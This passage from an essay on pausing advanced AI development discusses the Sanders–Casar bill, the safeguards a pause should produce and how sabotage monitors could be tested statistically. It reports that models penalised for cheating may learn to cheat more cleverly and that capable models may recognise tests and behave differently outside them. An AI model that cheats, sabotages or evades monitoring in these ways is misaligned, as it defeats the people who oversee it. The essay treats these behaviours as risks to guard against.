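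Amodei proposes that companies set voluntary standards while they wait for legislation. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pause in September show that they can act alone for a while. Both are short compared with the year or two Amodei wants.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation was in place. A company that dislikes a proposed rule now gains by delaying it, but under the bill delay would cost the company money. It would then have a reason to help Congress finish the regulation, though it might also press Congress to accept weak rules quickly.

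### What the time would have to produce

A year's pause in AI development would achieve very little if institutions did nothing differently during it. The moratorium on recombinant DNA was useful because biologists used it to work out precautions for each kind of experiment. A pause in AI would need to put similar safeguards in place: a reliable way to monitor more capable models, security good enough to prevent their theft, officials with the power and knowledge to stop a developer, and a way to check that rivals were keeping to the same limits.

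Monitoring is the hardest to promise, because it depends on a scientific advance. Christiano warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he considers the available remedies promising but partial. AI may help find better ones. The Noahpinion article *should we pace ai self improvement* describes an Anthropic project in which AI models achieved a 97 per cent improvement on an open problem in AI safety, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. If such results held up more widely, developers could slow work on AI capabilities while using AI to speed up safety work. People would still have to check that safety work, and a single project is weak evidence of how well AI would handle the harder problems.

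A milestone for monitoring could be precise. Testers might train models to attempt sabotage and measure how often a monitor catches them. To be 95 per cent confident that the monitor misses fewer than one attempt in 100, they would need about 300 varied attempts with no misses. But this would show only how the monitor performs on sabotage that people thought of planting. Pachocki expects more capable models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, so they might also behave differently outside the test.

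Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators can judge models one at a time, because nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model might do. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. If they are right, a pause would have to last until researchers had found a reliable way to judge models, and nobody can say how long that would take. A fixed end date would be easier to enforce, but developers could just wait for it. Ending the pause at a research milestone would encourage them to do the research, but it would also tempt them to declare success too early, so somebody with no stake in the next model would have to run the tests.
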